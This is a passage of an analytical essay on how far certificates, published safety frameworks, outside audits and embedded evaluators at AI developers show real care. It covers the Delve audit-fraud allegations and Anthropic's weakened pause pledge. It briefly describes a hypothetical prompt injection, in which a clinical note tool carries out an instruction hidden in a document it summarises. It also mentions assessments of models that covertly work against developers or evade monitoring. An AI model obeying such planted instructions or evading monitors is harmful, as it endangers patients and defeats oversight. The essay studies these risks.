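The practitioner's example is a hospital that wants to buy an AI tool for writing clinical notes. The vendor sends its ISO certificates and a security report, which are evidence of how it runs its business. It also sends the *system card* for the underlying model, a document in which the model's developer reports test results. But the developer ran those tests before the vendor retrained the model and connected it to a document retrieval system. The package therefore lacks the evidence the hospital needs, which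 is whether the finished tool is safe with its own patient records, software and clinicians. The hospital accepts the package anyway, because it looks like the ones it has accepted before and everyone assumes that someone else has checked.

The omission can matter a great deal because an attacker might hide an instruction in a document the tool will summarise, and a tool with access to clinical records might carry it out. This risk depends on what the hospital connects to the tool, so neither the developer's tests nor an audit of the vendor's management could have fully covered it.

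A certificate can be strong evidence of one quality and almost no evidence of another. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vendors, half have a sound process for managing AI. The certificate goes to 450 of those 500 and to 50 of the others, so its likelihood ratio for a sound process is 9. But a sound process might help only a little with the risks in a particular hospital, so that 60% of the vendors with one have a tool that is safe there, compared with 50% of the rest.

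| | Safe in this hospital | Unsafe in this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Certified vendors | 295 | 205 |
| Uncertified vendors | 255 | 245 |
| Share with a certificate | 54% | 46% |

The certificate has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 as evidence that the tool is safe in the hospital. The ratio was never higher, so the certificate hasn't been debased. It resembles the safety benchmarks that were invalid from the start, except that here the mistake is in how the reader interprets it. Stricter audits would do little to help this hospital, because they would only check management more carefully.

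A plain statement of what the auditor examined, when, and with what access would help buyers more than a certificate, if they read it. At present they may struggle to get such a statement. Tesseract Academy found no mention of ISO 42001 in the UKAS register nine months after BSI announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard. It advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for this standard, and the list of controls the company excluded. Even with all three, a hospital buying an AI tool would still have to test it in its own setting.

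### The allegations against Delve

The closest case to counterfeit badges in this market involves security reports rather than AI management. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software to help companies pass audits. It went through Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme, and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Most of its disputed work involved SOC 2, an American type of report that gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls.

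In December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an email saying that their confidential reports had leaked and were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers published detailed allegations in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The writer alleged that the company gave customers invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself.

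Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged to customers that an internal document with links to draft audit reports had become public through human error. But he called the claims of fraud false and assured them that their reports were valid.

DeepDelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and 81 leaked ISO 27001 forms. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. This repetition is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies that use the same template will describe their security in the same words. Delve replied on 20 March that many compliance platforms offer customers a fixed set of controls, so some overlap is normal, and that its templates were "starting points only", as Inc. reported.

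The test results are harder to explain in this way. The leak included 259 reports of the type in which an auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of months. All 259 recorded no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers, and all were missing the same word from the same sentence. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of no significant change in key staff, the probability that all 259 had none would be about 2 in a million. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had added a description of its business.

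These findings are strong evidence that someone copied conclusions into the drafts, but they don't prove that an auditor signed every draft unchanged. Delve maintains that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). To settle this, an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers.

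DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, and that these firms approved reports without real checks. Delve disputes this too, saying that customers can choose their auditor and that many other companies use the firms in its network.

The price might have made a customer suspicious. According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go to a competitor. It then added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the entire $6,000 had gone toward the test, that would have been only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says only an automated scan took place.

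Qian's studies of counterfeit shoes distinguished sellers who deceive buyers from buyers who knowingly deceive others, and DeepDelver describes both. The writer accuses Delve of misleading its customers, but also admits that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when they led to false answers to other companies' questions. Some of the writer's company's large customers never opened the report, but others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing adequate to show them.

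The Tech reported that Y Combinator dropped Delve after the allegations appeared. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, left Delve after a malware incident and planned to redo its certifications with another provider and an independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. Such customers have to pay again to prove their security, even if it was good all along. DeepDelver had named the AI company Lovable as a client, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable denied being one, which leaves open whether it had been a client earlier.

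Reports from spring 2026 mention no criminal charge against Delve and no court ruling on the allegations, so they should be treated as unproven. A lawsuit filed on 1 April accuses Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, of failing to protect personal information. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links the Mercor breach to Delve's audits, but it treats the alleged fraud as established. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be the ones that face legal claims.

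No evidence connects the Delve case to a fake ISO 42001 certificate. Delve's *Get ISO 42001 compliant in days, not months* advertised help with the standard on a timetable that adds up to two to five weeks, while Explore Agentic tells companies to expect 6 to 12 months. But a fast timetable isn't proof of fraud, and none of the 575 leaked files was an ISO 42001 document. ISO 42006 would prevent only part of what DeepDelver alleges, because it bars a certifier from advising its own clients but doesn't regulate a software company that prepares those clients for the audit.

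If the allegations are true, a leak, rather than a routine inspection, exposed the fakes. A company deciding whether to fake a certificate will therefore expect a lower chance of being caught than the several layers of auditors and accreditation bodies might suggest.

### What a common certificate can still do

A certificate that no longer sets companies apart may still hold them to a minimum standard. To keep ISO 42001 certification, a company has to name someone responsible for its AI, write down its risks and let an outsider check its work every year. The public benefit depends on how often certifiers refuse or withdraw certificates when companies don't meet these requirements. Public figures on this would be more useful than another company's announcement that it is the first of its kind to be certified.

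The lack of a certificate can also be informative, especially among large companies that can easily afford one. Suppose that 95% of careful large developers and 60% of careless ones are certified. Having a certificate then multiplies the odds that a large developer is careful by about 1.6, while lacking one divides them by 8.

Among small companies, a missing certificate is much weaker evidence of carelessness. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. If only 20% of careful small vendors and 10% of careless ones are certified, lacking a certificate divides the odds that a vendor is careful by about 1.1. A hospital that rejected every uncertified small vendor would turn away 90% of the careless ones, but also 80% of the careful ones.

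## Published safety frameworks and pledges

A company needs an auditor's approval to display an ISO 42001 certificate, but it chooses the tests and promises in its own safety framework and can rewrite them later. A framework can therefore lose value as evidence when more developers publish one, or when developers that already have one weaken its promises.

### From one policy to at least twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At that point, having a framework still set a developer apart because hardly anyone else had one.

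In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to develop frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. Four more signed later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counted 12 that December. The newer frameworks came from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere.

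About a year and a half after the summit, 12 of the 20 signatories had done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two that fell short were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

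A careless developer can write a safety framework about as easily as a careful one, and METR offers example drafts alongside its index of *Published company policies*. The burden differs only when a developer has to follow its framework and hold back a profitable model. The document is therefore good evidence of care only if ignoring it would lead to fines, lost customers or departing staff.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

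*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the contents of all 12 frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

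Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table compares the median in each of the four areas with the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting limits on risk and ways to measure it | 17% | 39% |
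| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet, and all 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. On preventing a loss of control over an AI system, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven scored zero on internal audits. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail.

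Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their rules, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a framework is a sham. But many of the frameworks would be hard to break, because companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and an outsider can't show that a company failed to consider something.

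The scores do show that frameworks differ, so a customer can learn more by reading two of them than by only checking that both exist. Suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones have a framework. Having one then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 as evidence that a developer is careful. If 60% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones name an official who can stop a release, naming one has a ratio of 6.

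This advantage may not last if customers start to rely on the scores. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54% overall, three times the median. They take this as evidence that companies could realistically do better. But they scored written commitments, not what companies did, so a careless company could get most of the way to 54% by copying the best passages from its rivals' documents.

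### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than published frameworks and pledges. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June for the Summer 2026 edition. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, using absolute standards instead of ranking them against each other. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

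| Company | Has a framework | Framework grade | Overall grade | Overall score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

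The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its tables give a C. The tables look right, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and the other companies' grades are all rounded down.

Having a framework was still informative across the nine companies, since all of the top four by overall score had one, compared with one of the bottom five. Frameworks count towards that score, but the same four companies lead if that area is left out. However, the reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so companies that publish more may have done better in every area.

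Among companies that have frameworks, having one does not show which company is safer. xAI received a D for its framework, only slightly better than the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received without one, and its overall score was lower than theirs. Reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker or oversight body, which made its limits "effectively non-binding". By contrast, they credited Anthropic's framework with detailed definitions and risk levels, and a named officer responsible for carrying it out.

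The index isn't fully independent confirmation of the SaferAI study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Experts less worried about such risks might have given higher grades.

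Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models like its own. Companies can download these models, adapt them and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. This is a reasonable objection to any measure that credits only the original developer's controls, but it is less convincing as a defence of Mistral's F for frameworks. An open developer can still publish which dangerous capabilities it tests for before releasing a model, and it arguably has more reason to, since it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Mistral had also promised to develop a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments.

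The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits, with some citing competition. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers worried that standards could fall across the industry if every company may relax its own when a rival does.

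### The same name with different promises

Unlike a handbag, a safety framework can change after a customer has relied on it. The framework can keep its name while its contents change, so a supplier may later drop the pledge that led a customer to choose it. eBay's "top rated seller" badge also kept its name when its criteria changed, but eBay chose the new criteria, not the sellers who displayed the badge, whereas an AI developer sets the conditions for the marker it displays.

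A safety framework can lose value as a signal even if nobody lies. Suppose customers treat a framework as evidence that a developer would hold back an unsafe model. When every framework includes a firm promise to hold back, 80% of the developers that would do so publish one, compared with 20% of the others, giving a likelihood ratio of 4. If developers drop the promise, those that wouldn't hold back can honestly publish a framework too. If 70% of them do and the other group stays at 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

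Anthropic's policy is the clearest real example. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table compares the first version (Anthropic, 2023) with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

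| Question | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| What if rivals' models are dangerous? | That "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
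| When could Anthropic loosen its restrictions? | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments | It sets fewer firm restrictions and has more freedom to judge each case |

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

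The difference matters most when a careless rival is close behind. Suppose Anthropic and a rival are each about to release an equally powerful model, and neither has adequate safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to wait anyway. Under version 3.0, it has made no such promise, because neither of the situations in which it promises to wait applies. A developer would also lose the most by pausing in this case, so outsiders could learn the most about it from a promise to pause.

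*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, stresses that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without lowering any existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. A customer worried about today's models might therefore prefer the new policy, but one worried about much more powerful future models has lost an important promise.

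### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research or influence the industry. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found its limits harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic put the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution, but the uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

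Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic might need for future models could be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy. Easy definitions would have been a less visible form of debasement, because the promise to pause would have stayed in the document but rarely applied.

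These reasons are serious, but most were foreseeable in 2023. The first policy warned of a "race to the bottom" and ruled out using other companies' dangerous language models as an excuse. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

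The 2023 document partly supports both sides. It let Anthropic's board change the policy but said that most changes would be incremental. It also allowed much looser restrictions in an emergency, but its example was a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, which is a much stronger reason than ordinary commercial competition.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. As in Donath's account, such distrust also hurts honest signallers, since a developer that still meant to keep a pause pledge would now find it harder to convince anyone.

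### Small changes and costly actions

Most revisions attract less attention. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders that this level's security had to stop, arguing that the risks didn't justify protection against the insiders it excluded.

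Some of the changes tighten oversight and others loosen it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required completely unredacted reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from the public report. Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy and a list of changes, so outsiders can track them, but a customer who checks only that the policy exists will miss them.

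In version 3.4, Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its other commitments don't cover. It did delay a model in November 2026, when it postponed the public release and limited employees' use of the model, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's systems for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay could be extended in January.

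Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a developer can hold back a model without an unconditional pledge to do so. It is also better evidence of care than a sentence in a policy, because delaying a product costs money. But Anthropic itself chose the delay and gave the reasons for it. The delay also can't show what the company would do if it faced an indefinite pause while a rival took the lead, which would be much more expensive.

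In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible practices are partly meant to be imitated. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. The public gains if rivals adopt the practice itself, even though Anthropic then stands out less, but copying only the document makes nobody safer. Amodei is drawing on personal experience, so we can't tell from his account which happens more often.

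### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Careful and careless developers covered by these laws will both have frameworks, which economists call pooling, so publishing one will show only that a company obeys the law. Failing to publish one will still be a clear warning.

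The laws can also make the contents of frameworks more trustworthy. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose that 80% of careful developers have outsiders test every model before release and say so in their frameworks. Only 10% of careless developers do this, but another 40% falsely claim to. Careful developers are then 1.6 times as likely as careless ones to make the claim (a likelihood ratio of 80/50). If the threat of fines stops three-quarters of the false claims, the ratio rises to 80/20, or 4, even though every developer has a framework.

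Fines of this size probably wouldn't stop many false claims. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $58 million in six weeks. If delaying a model for six weeks cost it 2% of that, or about $1.2 million, the loss would exceed the maximum fine for one violation. With a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $11.5 million to make breaking the promise unprofitable. Repeated violations and bad publicity could make breaking the promise more expensive. Larger developers have more to lose from both, but they also earn more by releasing a model early.

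Developers can also avoid fines by promising less. A promise to consider delaying a model that fails a particular test is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay it. Penalties could therefore make frameworks more truthful but less demanding. The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

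Regulators may not enforce the document that customers know best. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A customer would have to compare them to find out which promises could lead to a fine. A regulator can punish a false claim only if it learns what the developer did. Illinois goes further than California and New York here by requiring independent audits.

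## Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Customers who read a safety framework can't see whether the developer follows it, but an outside assessor with enough access can. A careless developer should also find an assessment harder to copy than a document, because it has more to fear than a careful one from what the assessors might find.

Suppose that an outside assessment brings a developer extra business worth 10, hosting the assessors costs 2, and the developer loses 40 if they publish a serious problem. The assessors find such a problem at 5% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones. A careful developer accepts the assessment because its expected cost is 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4, which is less than the 10 it gains. A careless developer refuses because its expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.

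If developers can keep 80% of serious findings out of the report, a careless developer's expected loss falls to 6, and it accepts the assessment too. But if assessors may tell readers that the developer removed something important, and the developer loses 15 when they do, the careless developer's expected loss rises to 12 and it refuses again. An assessment's value as a marker therefore depends on what assessors may publish as well as what they may see.

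### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of companies that develop the most capable AI. It argues that publishing more information can't create enough trust by itself, because companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential and outsiders often need expertise to interpret the rest. Auditors would examine the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. At present, most outside assessors see only public information and products. Developers that allow more access usually do so through private contracts, which let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

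The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system performs | Yes, the best practice as of January 2026 |
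| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and procedures | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough checks to expose serious deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Only the highest level of audit can rule out serious deception, and it is not yet feasible. Today's audits are therefore better evidence against carelessness than against lying, since a developer that deliberately hid a dangerous model might pass any of them.

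Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An ISO 42001 certificate, by comparison, lasts three years with a yearly check.

Their other safeguards address the problem of certifiers being paid by the companies they certify. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a friendly one. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal. All three organisations assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to check the argument carefully,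 but the safeguards would also restrict them.

### Certifying results

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want an independent certificate that depends on what happens when people use an AI system. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose buyers would pay 15 for a careful developer's system and 7 for a careless one's, and half the systems are of each kind. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 11. If a careful system costs 12 to make, careful developers leave the market.

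Voluntary disclosure may not solve this problem. A company that describes its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, so an honest document can cost more to publish than a vague one. Spence's model requires the opposite. Investors aren't well placed to tell the difference. In a survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

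A certificate for results would help the hospital that wanted to know whether a finished note-writing tool was safe with its own patients, and it would make scope laundering harder. But good evidence about results takes time to collect, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Such evidence is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes, since a system can have an excellent record until the first one. Audits inside the developer are better suited to those risks.

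### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six people involved have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

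Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

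METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work before this arrangement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In a later, openly critical review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the models, but the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

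METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It published one review of the original report and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. A customer who knew only that METR had reviewed the report would not have known any of this.

In November 2026, METR published its first results from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised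 by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors progress faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work began in August, so METR may have agreed to the broader terms before the narrower ones existed. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

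METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports those conclusions. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR reports that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside opinion is especially useful here because a company that sets its own threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't reached it. But METR accepted the company's overall conclusion in both 2026 reviews. The arrangement would be tested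 most if METR decided that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

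| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Can't freely publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of the run | The first phase mainly covers this one run |
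| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's and use its own analysis software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings |

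The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense if publishing a security flaw immediately would help attackers, but it also means a customer may choose a model with a problem the assessors already know about.

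Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves the staff it sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027.

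The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Its example is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside assessors have usually tested the final version of a model, but this problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce may examine at least one internal model, but the public will see results only for released ones.

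Apollo Research has a different restriction. If an employee tells its team that someone switched off a monitoring system during a test, the team can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such conditions an essential part of the agreement. In the example at the start of this section, a right like this was enough to keep the careless developer out.

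Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing, a criticism Mowshowitz makes. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Such help can benefit a company a lot, but customers shouldn't count it as an independent check.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Altman said outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly important. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the access isn't what Altman had promised. OpenAI says it is fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds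 this plausible. Both programmes have "embedded" evaluators, so a customer who knows only that word wouldn't know that their access differs.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, as well as its access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. The rules for accountants would treat comparable personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

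Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms. The promise not to veto reports addresses part of the criticism, but not the point that access can be revoked. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for fees, but it needs access to do this kind of work, which could make it reluctant to provoke the company. METR's criticism in May suggests that it can resist such pressure, at least on a question where it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

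Even a fully independent auditor would need specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove false. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established rules, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable but wants the evidence to be public so that more researchers can help develop standards.

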